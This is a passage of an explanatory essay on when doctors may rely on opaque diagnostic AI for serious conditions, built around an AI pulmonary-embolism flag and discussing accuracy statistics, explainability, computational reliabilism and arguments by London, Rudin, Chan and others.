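# When doctors may rely on black-box AI to diagnose serious conditions

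## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a scan, a tissue sample or a patient's records to estimate whether a disease is present. Gitau (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that such software now performs nearly as well as specialists, or better, on narrow benchmarks in radiology, pathology and dermatology. Much of this software gives no reasons that a person could follow. Doctors, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a doctor may rely on such unexplained answers when the suspected condition is serious.

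Suppose a patient has a CT scan to stage a cancer. The hospital's software screens the images and flags a possible pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal clot in an artery of the lung. A coloured patch on the scan marks the suspected clot in the upper right lung. The radiologist studies the vessels under the patch and sees no clot, and the software provides no further information. The patient probably needs blood-thinning drugs today if the clot is real, but otherwise the drugs would bring a risk of bleeding with no benefit.

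The patient is hypothetical, but a Dublin hospital has used a commercial tool in this way since February 2023. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) reports one case there in which the tool flagged lymph nodes as a clot. The radiologist also has reason to doubt her own reading. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* cites miss rates for pulmonary embolism of 8 to 50%. *Advancements in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in the Radiological Detection* describes a test in which a tool found 29 embolisms that radiologists had at first missed, and the miss rate fell from 15.6% to 3%.

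If she had looked again and found the clot, she would not have needed to rely on the tool, which would only have prompted her to look. She relies on it when she cannot decide from her own reading and acts on the output because the tool produced it. Reliance also comes in degrees. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, object that many arguments treat using AI as if it meant using only AI. For example, a radiologist in Dublin who cannot confirm or rule out a finding the tool has flagged orders a CT pulmonary angiogram, a scan timed to show the lung arteries clearly.

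### Black boxes and explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term "black box" both to a function too complicated for any human to understand and to one that its owner keeps secret. Publishing the code would end the secrecy but not the complexity, which is what makes the radiologist's problem hard. In this stricter sense, a black box is a tool whose steps from input to answer people cannot follow, even when they can inspect its parts. For example, an image-reading network may contain millions of numerical weights, and an engineer could print out every one and still not know why the network flagged a particular scan.

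*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes training opacity from inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the training data produced the model's weights. Small changes in the data, even in their order, can leave the model in a different final state. Inference opacity means that experts cannot explain why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. A model can have one without the other. For example, if a model were a list of a million rules, each computed from a simple count of past patients, anyone could trace where a given rule came from, but nobody could hold the whole list in mind to see why it yielded a particular diagnosis. The radiologist's difficulty is inference opacity, while training opacity is more of a worry for whoever has to judge what the tool might have learned by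 mistake.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read and check how it actually works. For a suspected clot, it might be a short table of points for heart rate, recent surgery and a swollen leg. Rudin treats interpretability as something that comes in degrees and depends on the field, since a form of model that suits a table of blood results may not suit an image.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's answer that another method produces afterwards. It approximates how the model works and may misstate it. One example is the coloured patch on the radiologist's screen, which is a saliency map. It highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Another common method, SHAP, estimates how much each feature pushed a prediction above or below the average. Rudin objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it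 uses them. In her example, the map of the evidence for labelling a photograph "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the map for labelling it "flute". Similarly, a patch over the upper right lung could cover a lymph node or a clot, so it doesn't show which one the model responded to. Hatherley and colleagues think such explanations can still help doctors, but that is a claim about how people perform with them and needs its own evidence.

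### What the counts mean

In the last four months of 2023 the Dublin tool analysed 4,344 scans that doctors had ordered for reasons other than a suspected clot. The results, from O'Herlihy and colleagues, were these (the two larger counts in the "no clot" column follow by subtraction):

| | Radiologists reported a clot | Radiologists reported no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged the scan | 21 | 6 | 27 |
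| Tool did not flag it | 11 | 4,306 | 4,317 |
| Total | 32 | 4,312 | 4,344 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 21 of 32, or 65.6%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 4,306 of 4,312, or 99.9%. Both are calculated from known diagnoses, which a radiologist looking at a flagged scan does not have. She needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged scans that show the condition, here 21 of 27, or 77.8%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that are clear, here 99.7%.

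The 77.8% covers all flags, including those where the clot was plain once somebody looked, so even that is not quite the figure she needs. The table has no true clots among the flags that a radiologist examined and rejected, because a clot counted only if it was in the signed radiology report. O'Herlihy and colleagues re-examined the images of the six false alarms and traced them to flow artefacts, streaks and lymph nodes, so the radiologists were probably right. But a count based on the radiologists' reports is poorly suited to finding cases where the tool was right and the final report was wrong, and clots that both missed are hidden among the 4,306.

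Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. The Dublin tool's accuracy was 99.6% even though it missed a third of the clots, because clots were rare. A program that never flagged anything would have been right about 4,312 of the 4,344 scans, an accuracy of 99.3%. *Advancements in Machine Learning* reports another embolism tool with the same 99.6% accuracy but a sensitivity of 91.6%, which means it missed about one clot in twelve.

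The same thing happens wherever the finding that decides the diagnosis is rare. Gitau studies multiple myeloma, a cancer that pathologists diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. Plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of a sample, so a model can score well by classifying the other cells correctly, even if it does badly on plasma cells.

Accuracy can also favour a tool that gets the probabilities wrong, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Most tools compute a probability and raise a flag when it passes some threshold. Suppose doctors want to investigate anyone with more than a 10% chance of a clot, and every patient in a group has a 12% chance. A tool that correctly estimates 12% flags them all, and about 88 in every 100 flags count as errors because those patients have no clot.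 A tool that wrongly estimates 5% flags nobody and is about 88% accurate. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure improper when false probabilities can score better than true ones. Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm as equal errors, which they seldom are in medicine.

Predictive value depends on how common the disease is, so an alert from the same software can be much stronger evidence in one clinic than in another. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a radiologist's guide to these tools, reports one tool's results from more than 3,000 cancer patients at a single centre. The tool found 36 of 37 clots and had a specificity of 97.7%, but only 36 of its 104 alerts were correct, a predictive value of 34.6%. Clots were far more common in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026), a study at three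 hospitals in Xinjiang, where 45% of patients whose doctors already suspected a clot had one. If the cancer centre's tool kept its sensitivity and specificity in that group, about 97% of its alerts would be correct.

Reliability is how consistently a tool stays accurate across patients, places and time. Developers can measure it only by testing the tool on patients whose data were not used to build it. *The promise and limitations of artificial intelligence in CTPA-based pulmonary embolism detection* gives sensitivities between 75 and 97% for embolism tools on dedicated lung-artery scans. It reports that one algorithm's performance held up when researchers moved from internal tests to outside cases. Sensitivity rose from 96.1 to 98.4%, but specificity fell from 94.6 to 89.9%, so the share of clot-free patients who got a false alarm nearly doubled.

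### Serious, urgent, and what to do about it

Prince and Savulescu (2025), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, separate two properties that discussions of high-stakes medicine often treat as one. Seriousness is how much harm the condition does if doctors miss it or treat it wrongly. Urgency is how little time there is to decide. Their example of a very serious condition that is usually not urgent is Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that patients live with for 15 to 20 years after onset. A doctor who suspects it can usually take weeks to repeat a test or ask a colleague. A large fresh clot in a main lung artery is both serious and urgent, and waiting for a better explanation puts the patient at risk.

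How serious a condition is depends more on the particular finding than on the name of the disease. Nobody is sure how much harm small clots in the outer branches do when they are found by chance. O'Herlihy and colleagues cite a study in which most such clots, left unreported and untreated, shrank or disappeared, but almost a quarter of the patients had a clot that grew or a new one. This matters for AI because the tool seems to change which clots doctors see. After the Dublin hospital introduced it, reports of incidental clots in the segmental arteries, which are some way out from the main trunk, rose from 4 to 23 over periods of equal length, with only slightly more scans in the later period.

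Diagnosing is also distinct from choosing a treatment. Whether a clot is present is a question of fact, but whether to thin the blood of a frail patient who bleeds easily depends partly on what she is willing to risk. Prince and Savulescu argue that she must share in that choice even where her doctor may leave the diagnosis to a reliable machine. The distinction is sound, but in practice a diagnosis tends to lead to treatment, so anyone who relies on the tool for the first is often, in effect, relying on it for the second. Across both periods in Dublin, 40 of the 52 incidental clots led to an immediate change in care, mostly starting or increasing blood thinners.

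### More accurate than what?

The claim that a tool is "more accurate than doctors" does not specify what the doctors had to work with. Prince and Savulescu mention Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which beat experienced physicians by a factor of four in a test where the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or chatbots. That result is relevant to a doctor who must decide alone, but much less so to a radiologist in a hospital, who can consult a colleague or order the dedicated scan. She may have to decide whether to act on the tool's flag now or wait for the angiogram, and she cannot settle that just by knowing that the tool outperforms an unaided reader.

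In the Xinjiang study, how useful the tool appears depends heavily on the comparison chosen. At the largest of the three hospitals, the tool alone detected 80.7% of clots and radiologists alone detected 87.3%. Radiologists who saw the tool's output after their own reading detected 95.3%, with almost no change in specificity (90.3% before, 90.8% after). The tool therefore detected fewer clots than the radiologists did, but it looks valuable as an aid to them. Some of the gain may come simply from reading the scan twice, since no group took a second look without AI. Tudi and colleagues also excluded scans on which the senior radiologists could not agree, which are the scans where the radiologist in the opening case most needs help.

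If an interpretable model were just as accurate, it is hard to see why anyone would accept a black box for a serious diagnosis. Rudin denies that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable. On structured data with meaningful features, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. She points to a three-rule model, using only age and past crimes, that predicted reoffending as well as a proprietary tool widely used in American courts. Blackman and Veerapen reply that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, but the two could still be equally accurate, so it doesn't refute Rudin's claim. Testing has to show how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model loses for a given disease. Rudin's claim is harder to defend for scans. She grants that deep learning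 brought major gains in computer vision, and argues only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

### Three views

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed thirty-four publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. Some argue that a doctor may rely on a black box once rigorous testing has shown it to be accurate enough. Others argue that a serious diagnosis needs an explanation, however good the tool's record. Prince and Savulescu argue that accuracy and reliability are always necessary, but that whether they are enough depends on the case.

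## The view that proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London gave an influential argument for this view in 2019. He was replying to people who think that any expert a doctor consults, human or machine, should be able to justify its advice. William Swartout, a computer scientist who built an early program that explained its own advice, thought a doctor should be able to ask such a program whether it had considered some factor, and that the program should be able to show that its answer rests on sound medical principles. London grants that deep-learning tools cannot justify their advice in this way, but he thinks the same is true of much of ordinary medicine.

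### London's argument

London starts with structural engineering, where the demand for explanation makes sense. Engineers know how loads, spans and materials interact, so an engineer who can explain a bridge's design has given good evidence that it will stand. That is true only because the theory behind the explanation is fairly complete, and medical theory is much less complete. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III trials, the last stage of testing before approval, fail there.

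He then gives cases in which a plausible explanation did harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed they were wrong. A mistaken theory of how drugs act led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

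London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where theory is incomplete. Suppose a hospital can choose between a black box that detects 90% of clots and a simple scoring table that detects 85%, with the same rate of false alarms. Among 1,000 patients with a clot, the black box would miss 100 and the table would miss 150. London would ask how patients benefit from a model their doctors can understand if it misses 50 more clots. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is firm assurance of a benefit that offsets the risk.

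London objects only to a general rule favoring simpler models, and he allows one wherever somebody can show that it benefits patients. His objection also applies only where the simpler model is less accurate, which Rudin disputes for much structured data. The breast-cancer cases are less relevant than they look because the surgeons had an explanation but no test, whereas a hospital could test the points table as thoroughly as the black box. The history is a strong reason never to accept an explanation in place of a test, but it gives little reason to think that an explanation adds nothing once somebody has tested both tools.

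London also supports that second claim by arguing that readable models tempt people to mistake associations for causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of returning to hospital. A doctor who can see that link still doesn't know what the negative test indicates or how to keep the patient well. Critics of black boxes often cite a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, but London thinks the mistake was to expect an answer that the data could not provide.

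### Drugs that nobody could explain

Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparing black-box AI with drugs doctors already prescribe. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. London argues that if those prescriptions were acceptable, opacity alone cannot make a diagnostic tool unacceptable.

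Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, thinks doctors should avoid black boxes unless they can confirm the answer themselves or the patient is in dire straits. He rejects the comparison with lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows that her patient has unstable moods, and she knows or can look up who took part in the trials and how many of them improved. Those facts are her reasons for prescribing it. When a black box recommends a treatment, she gets the recommendation and perhaps a probability of success, but she cannot tell which facts about her patient weighed heavily. A full list of the model's inputs would not help, because the model may have given some of them almost no weight.

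Chan considers the obvious objection that the doctor could look up the trials of whatever treatment the tool recommends. He answers that if the trials show the treatment works for her patient's illness, she has confirmed the advice herself and is using the tool only as a prompt. The tool would be most valuable when it found a treatment that nobody had yet tested for that illness, and then the published trials could not give her reasons for using it.

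This is convincing for tools that choose treatments, but less so for a tool that looks for one disease. A radiologist whose tool flags a clot can find out what sort of patients it was tested on and how often its flags were right. Chan lists the same kinds of facts for lithium. The radiologist doesn't know why this scan produced a flag, but a psychiatrist doesn't know why lithium steadies a particular patient either, and both can still give reasons for relying on them.

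Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, raise a different doubt, about the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way for decades, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. How aspirin works is also a natural fact, whereas people decide how an algorithm works. A manufacturer can freeze its software after testing, but the patients may still change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a tool that judges the severity of cancers in an area where a toxic factory has made severe cancers more common. The tool rightly reports a severe cancer when a scan from that area is doubtful. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the tool still gives the same answers. Surgeons may then remove tumours that would never have threatened the patients' health, and this overtreatment is hard to notice because patients who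 never needed the operation tend to do well after it.

An accuracy study could miss this harm for a similar reason. It measures whether a tool's output matches a reference diagnosis, whereas a trial of lithium measures whether patients get better. Véliz and colleagues hold that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. London also wants trials that measure outcomes patients care about, so he and his critics are close on this point. Accuracy is still the right measure for the diagnosis itself, but the comparison with lithium holds for the decision to start blood thinners only if someone has shown that patients treated on the basis of the tool's diagnosis do better.

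### The doctor's own judgement

London also compares black boxes with doctors. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in trials, so doctors draw on experience to adjust for age, sex or other illnesses. It may be unclear what information they used, or whether equally qualified colleagues would agree. London describes this judgement as the work of a neural network in the clinician's head that others often cannot inspect. He gives little weight to the reasons a doctor offers afterwards, because people can usually find several plausible explanations for the same decision. Developers can at least readily measure software's accuracy and improve it.

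London has treatment in mind here, but the comparison carries over to reading scans, where an experienced radiologist may sense that something is wrong before she can say what. London goes too far, though, in treating a stated reason only as a report of someone's thinking. Suppose a colleague looks at the disputed scan, says there is a clot, and points to a dark gap that runs through three neighbouring images of the artery. The colleague may have noticed something else first and found the gap afterwards, but the radiologist can still inspect the gap, and it is evidence of a clot either way. The coloured patch on the screen only shows her where to look. London's comparison therefore fits a colleague who says only "I don't like the look of that artery", but it fits less well once the colleague gives reasons that somebody can check.

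### Scanners

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add a comparison with MRI scanners to answer the claim that doctors cannot be responsible for results they cannot explain. Doctors are responsible for how they use scanners, even though they don't fully understand them and even when the machine causes a mistake. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can be responsible for their use of AI tools in the same way.

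This comparison is weak because some people do understand how the scanner works. If a strange shadow appears on an image, the doctor can call a physicist who knows how the machine turns signals into pictures and can work out whether the shadow comes from the patient or the equipment. Nobody can do this for a black box, because even the engineers who built it cannot trace how it produced its output. The comparison shows that a doctor need not understand all her instruments herself, but it does not show that she can safely use one that nobody understands. It also fits diagnosis poorly, since a scanner produces an image for a doctor to interpret, while a diagnostic tool does some of the interpreting.

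Lang, in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, accepts the comparison with scanners but sees a problem when the AI makes an error. The best way to reduce medical errors is to find out what contributed to each one and change it. Lang fears that this will be impossible when the error came from an opaque tool. A hospital might know that its software is 97% accurate and have to accept that it will keep misdiagnosing 3% of patients for reasons nobody can identify. Retraining might fix the fault slowly or not at all. He considers this a serious moral drawback even if errors are rare, because doctors who admit a failure should be able to assure the victims that others will not be harmed in the same way.

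Lang's worry is reasonable, but people can investigate some errors without understanding the model, as the Dublin researchers did with their tool's false alarms. A hospital that knows its tool sometimes mistakes lymph nodes for clots can warn its radiologists, and the manufacturer can retrain the tool on more scans of lymph nodes and test whether it improves. But the hospital and manufacturer still could not say why the tool flagged some nodes and not others, so they could not be sure that retraining had removed the cause.

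The comparison with drugs holds up best for diagnosis, even though drugs are treatments, because it depends on a record of results. The remaining difficulty is to say when such a record justifies a doctor in believing the next result.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma's answer is computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Nico Formanek developed in 2018 for computer simulations. It builds on process reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people are justified in believing what they see in good light even if they don't know how vision works. Similarly, under computational reliabilism, a belief that comes from a reliable computational process is justified even if the process is opaque. Durán and Jongsma give the example of software that calculates chemotherapy doses.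 If the software is reliable, staff are justified in believing that the dose is right.

Durán and Formanek also distinguish reliability from luck. Their condition can be written as an inequality between two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results came from an unreliable process by luck)

A tool might get its first twenty scans right by chance, which would be no reason to trust it on the twenty-first. But the inequality doesn't set a minimum for the first probability, so a process that was right 60% of the time would satisfy it if the lucky process were right 50% of the time.

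On process reliabilism alone, a doctor's belief could be justified even if she had no idea that the tool was reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that computational reliabilism is stricter, because she must also be able to give reasons for thinking so. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons, which they call reliability indicators:

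- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result is an artefact of the model, for example by seeing whether an embolism tool's flags change when they slightly alter the brightness of the scans.
- A history of use, including failures as well as successes.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the system and its results.

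Durán and Jongsma focus most on expert knowledge, because medicine depends heavily on it and because a system's reliability varies between institutions. They cite Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer treatment and whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

None of these indicators requires anyone to follow the model's steps, and Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program can make those steps clear. Suppose engineers use one to explain a skin-cancer classifier by relating its answers to the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor still needs a reason to think the explanation correctly describes the classifier, and the second program may be just as opaque. A third program to explain the second would have the same problem.

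This is a good argument against taking post hoc explanations on trust. It doesn't apply to interpretable models, because the doctor can read the model itself without a second program. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory, because if testing can show that an opaque tool diagnoses reliably, it might also show that an opaque program explains reliably, and then nobody would need a third program. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, welcomes the reliabilist approach but argues that Durán and Jongsma conflate different types of opacity and so underestimate some methods of making models transparent.

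Véliz and colleagues notice that Durán and Jongsma contradict themselves, writing in one place that computational reliabilism does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. The second statement comes in a passage that proposes transparency as an additional indicator of reliability, so the most charitable reading is that transparency helps where it is available.

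### Why a justified belief is not enough to act on

Durán and Jongsma do not think a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to prevent the infection, while others would wait for the first symptoms because the baby might suffer side effects needlessly. Both groups believe the algorithm and consider their choice the safest, but they weigh overtreatment and undertreatment differently. Other decisions depend on the patient's own values. Durán and Jongsma therefore want tools to offer a range of suitable treatments, and they want doctors to be able to explain those treatments even if they cannot explain the algorithm.

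Véliz and colleagues accept this distinction between believing and acting but think it can be unclear in practice. A tool that seems only to report a diagnosis may contain a judgement about what counts as a healthy body. A tool that recommends chemotherapy may rely on the assumption that a longer life is worth a certain amount of pain, and neither patient nor doctor can check. Durán and Jongsma attribute such threats to autonomy to a lack of choice, not to opacity. That seems right for a tool that flags clots. Its most important value judgement is probably the threshold at which it raises a flag, and the manufacturer can publish that number without explaining the network. For a tool that ranks treatments, Véliz and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the trade-offs may be spread throughout the model.

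### Accountability and the authors' response

*Coming to Terms with the Black Box Problem* (2021) replies directly to London, accepting that statistical validation is necessary but denying that it is sufficient, because patients' trust in doctors also depends on accountability. It concludes that hospitals should not use AI systems that create serious gaps in accountability, however well they perform in tests. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) suggest that the people involved could fill these gaps by voluntarily taking some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault, which would make black-box tools permissible. This would give an injured patient somebody to turn to, but it would not by itself help anyone find the cause and prevent the next injury.

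Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, explain that they never meant the list of indicators to be complete or ranked by importance. Different indicators give different degrees of trust, and people can add more. They adopt commentator Thomas Grote's suggestion that measuring the uncertainty of a system's results could be one indicator, though it would not be enough alone. They also agree with Lang that responsibility includes preventing harm. A doctor should at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. In an article with Sand (2021), they add that doctors should be aware of any decline in their own skills and monitor the tool for a loss of accuracy.

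This makes the theory more flexible, since somebody who agrees with Véliz and colleagues about randomised trials can add such trials to the list. But the indicators have no order of importance, so a hospital has little guidance when they conflict, for instance when a tool has done well in published tests but badly at a nearby hospital. The duty to judge whether an output is reasonable is also least helpful in difficult cases. A radiologist would easily reject a flag in a place where no clot could form, but the disputed flag is over an artery where a clot is quite possible.

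### Dividing the work among institutions

Few doctors have the time or training to assess all these indicators, and Schmidt and Blatt think most should not have to. They accept computational reliabilism for some uses of opaque systems but doubt that it can replace explanation in every sensitive use.

Their main criticism is that the theory attributes reliability to the computer alone, although it is a person using the computer who forms the belief. In one of their examples, a robot's camera labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that it is certainly a door, while somebody who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. They report that Durán himself wrote in 2025 that the process includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm.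 So a radiologist needs to know both the tool's own sensitivity and how often radiologists like her reach the right diagnosis when they use it.

Schmidt and Blatt also think that how often the process must be right depends on the stakes. They use a well-known example from philosophy, in which a man drives home on Friday without depositing a cheque because he remembers that his bank is open on Saturdays. If being wrong would cost him a small fine, it seems natural to say he knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, it seems that he doesn't know until he has checked, although his memory is just as good. Schmidt and Blatt think the rate of true beliefs must be quite high for medical diagnostic tools, and that users must also give fuller reasons for trusting them. Some philosophers deny that the stakes can affect what a person knows, but this may not matter much for medicine, since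 they can still hold that a doctor needs stronger evidence before she acts on a belief when more is at stake.

Certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to scrutiny, would do most of the assessment. Developers would give them a "construction model" listing the system's main parts, how these interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This model would not explain any particular output, but producing it would require somebody to know roughly how the system works and where it may go wrong, so Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism cannot avoid every demand for transparency. Certifiers could also ask for something like clinical trials, and they would have to examine the training of users as well as the software.

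A radiologist could then defend relying on a tool by pointing to its certificate, without studying the tests herself. Her defence would depend on the quality of the certifier's work. If the certifier had tested only the software, and not how radiologists used it, the certificate would not show what Schmidt and Blatt say she needs to know.

### When the condition is serious

People who hold that proven accuracy is enough cannot demand an explanation just because a disease is fatal. On London's reasoning, the more serious the disease, the stronger the case for the more accurate tool, because each extra missed diagnosis does more harm. Supporters of this view must also accept that some patients will die from errors nobody can explain, if more would die otherwise.

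The view also requires strong proof of accuracy. London wants regulators to limit each tool to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the tool on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and find out where its accuracy drops. Before clinics adopt it, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients from the time they enroll. Hospitals should then keep checking it. London's argument does not justify relying on a tool for a serious diagnosis just because it scored well on one collection of old scans.

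The evidence must also cover the kind of case in which the doctor relies on the tool. For the disputed flag, the doctor needs to know how often flags are right when a radiologist has looked and seen no clot. The Dublin figures do not measure this. Until someone does, even a firm believer in proven accuracy should not start blood thinners on the tool's record alone. A dedicated scan of the lung arteries is the better next step if there is time. If the tool proved right in most of these disagreements, a radiologist who holds this view would have to trust the flag over her own reading, even though her own reading is the only one she can explain.

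## The view that a serious diagnosis needs an explanation

A radiologist who trusts the tool's flag over her own reading has to tell the patient about a clot she cannot see. If the patient asks how she knows, she can describe the tool's record but not what it found in this scan. Several philosophers and computer scientists think doctors should avoid this position when the diagnosis is serious, and some would give up a little accuracy to do so.

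People who hold this view want different things. Some want a doctor who can explain the diagnosis to her patient. Others want her to know why the tool gave its answer, so that she can weigh it against her own view. Others want experts to examine how the model works and remove its mistakes before anyone uses it on patients. A hospital could meet one of these demands without meeting the others. For instance, a radiologist who confirms a clot on a second scan can explain the diagnosis while knowing nothing about how the tool works.

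### What a doctor owes her patient

Chan appeals to doctors' duty of care. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors should give care that is effective and that respects patients' dignity and autonomy. Chan claims that doctors cannot do this unless they can explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Chan concludes that a doctor who relies on a black box gives worse care, even if the tool is reliable.

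Chan gives several reasons. Some patients refuse to believe bad news only because they know too little, and a doctor who can explain the diagnosis may remove their doubt before it delays treatment. Others want to understand what is happening to them, and a doctor who gives them an informative answer treats them with respect, even if the answer changes nothing else. Explanation also helps patients keep taking a treatment with unpleasant side effects. Chan cites a study in which patients were more likely to follow their treatment if the doctor had answered all their questions.

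That study doesn't show that patients need an explanation of the software. A doctor can tell a patient what a clot is, how dangerous it is, what the drugs do and how often the tool's flags are right. Chan himself quotes researchers who think patients have more faith in a doctor who admits ignorance and promises to find out than in one who dismisses the question. A radiologist seems to be doing what those researchers recommend when she says that she doesn't know why the software marked this spot, but that another scan should settle whether it is a clot.

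His argument is stronger where no further test exists. He mentions using AI to predict suicide attempts from clinical databases, and no scan could confirm such a prediction. If a doctor tells a patient that software rates her as high-risk, but the doctor cannot say why, she has good reason to feel that nobody has listened to her.

Chan allows two exceptions. Doctors may use a black box as a "co-pilot" if they can confirm its answer themselves, much as a writer can see that a word is misspelled once a spellchecker underlines it. He thinks this could do a lot of good because diagnostic errors are common. The US National Academies estimate that such errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. If a doctor cannot confirm the answer, Chan suggests that she consult a colleague. If she still disagrees with the tool, she may follow her own judgement or tell the patient about the disagreement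 and let the patient decide.

Following her own judgement could harm patients. Suppose the tool proved right in 60 of every 100 disagreements that remained after a colleague had reviewed the case. A doctor who always followed her own judgement would leave 60 patients with untreated clots and spare 40 others a drug they didn't need. Being able to explain her decisions seems unlikely to make up for that. Letting the patient decide seems better, but a patient might choose to follow the tool. Chan would then be permitting reliance on an answer that no doctor had confirmed, which is what he set out to restrict.

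The other exception is for patients whose prognosis is so poor that, Chan says, they have little to lose by giving up explainability. Chan also says that the tool's potential benefits for them significantly outweigh the damage to care. Presumably their doctors could not explain the illness, or treatment has failed. The patient must give informed consent, and Chan would borrow other conditions from the rules for experimental therapies.

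How many serious cases this exception covers depends on whether the patient must have run out of other options. If the benefits only have to outweigh the damage, the exception could cover most serious diagnoses for which the tool is clearly more accurate, since avoiding a death matters more than having an explanation. Chan's position would then differ little from weighing accuracy against explanation case by case. If the patient must also have run out of other options, the exception is narrow. It would cover somebody with an undiagnosed illness that no treatment has helped, but not a patient with a newly suspected cancer that surgeons could cure, even though she may benefit most from an accurate diagnosis. It would also exclude an unconscious patient, unless somebody could consent for him.

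The comparison with experimental therapies suggests that Chan means the narrow version. That reading keeps his view distinct, but under it he would withhold an unconfirmed answer from many seriously ill people who could still be treated.

### Whether doctors must follow a better tool

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, begin by assuming that AI systems will eventually be more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than the best human practitioners in some areas of medicine. They argue that doctors will then be obliged, other things being equal, to bring their judgements into line with these systems' output, which seems to favour black boxes. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. For the same reasons, the specialist should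 follow a tool that surpasses them in these ways.

Bjerring and Busch say the obligation might be overridden if doctors have practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or if patients have a right to refuse AI diagnosis. The obligation also holds only if the doctor has no relevant information that the tool lacks. They cite an eye-disease network with an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study, but note that the gap between such systems and doctors shrank considerably when the doctors could also use patients' histories and clinical notes. They avoid this problem by assuming that future systems will have more information than any doctor. A radiologist today can't assume this, because she may know from an earlier biopsy that the patient has swollen lymph nodes, while the tool has only the scan.

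*Relational ethics and structural epistemic injustice of AI* challenges the obligation for a different reason. Decision-support systems may exclude patients and staff from the processes that produce medical knowledge, and so neglect what patients know about living with a disease.

Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor's obligation to follow the better tool conflicts with her profession's ideal of patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information, deliberate together and reach a common understanding. A doctor who doesn't know the reasons for a recommendation cannot share them, so the patient cannot weigh them. Bjerring and Busch think doctors who use black boxes can still treat patients as individuals, since a doctor and patient can discuss the patient's values and turn down a recommendation that clashes with them. They do not say whether the obligation or the ideal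 should take priority.

### Whether validation is enough for a shared decision

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares two views. On the Validation View, a doctor may use a black box's output if the tool has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices must pass. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the tool produced that output. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together.

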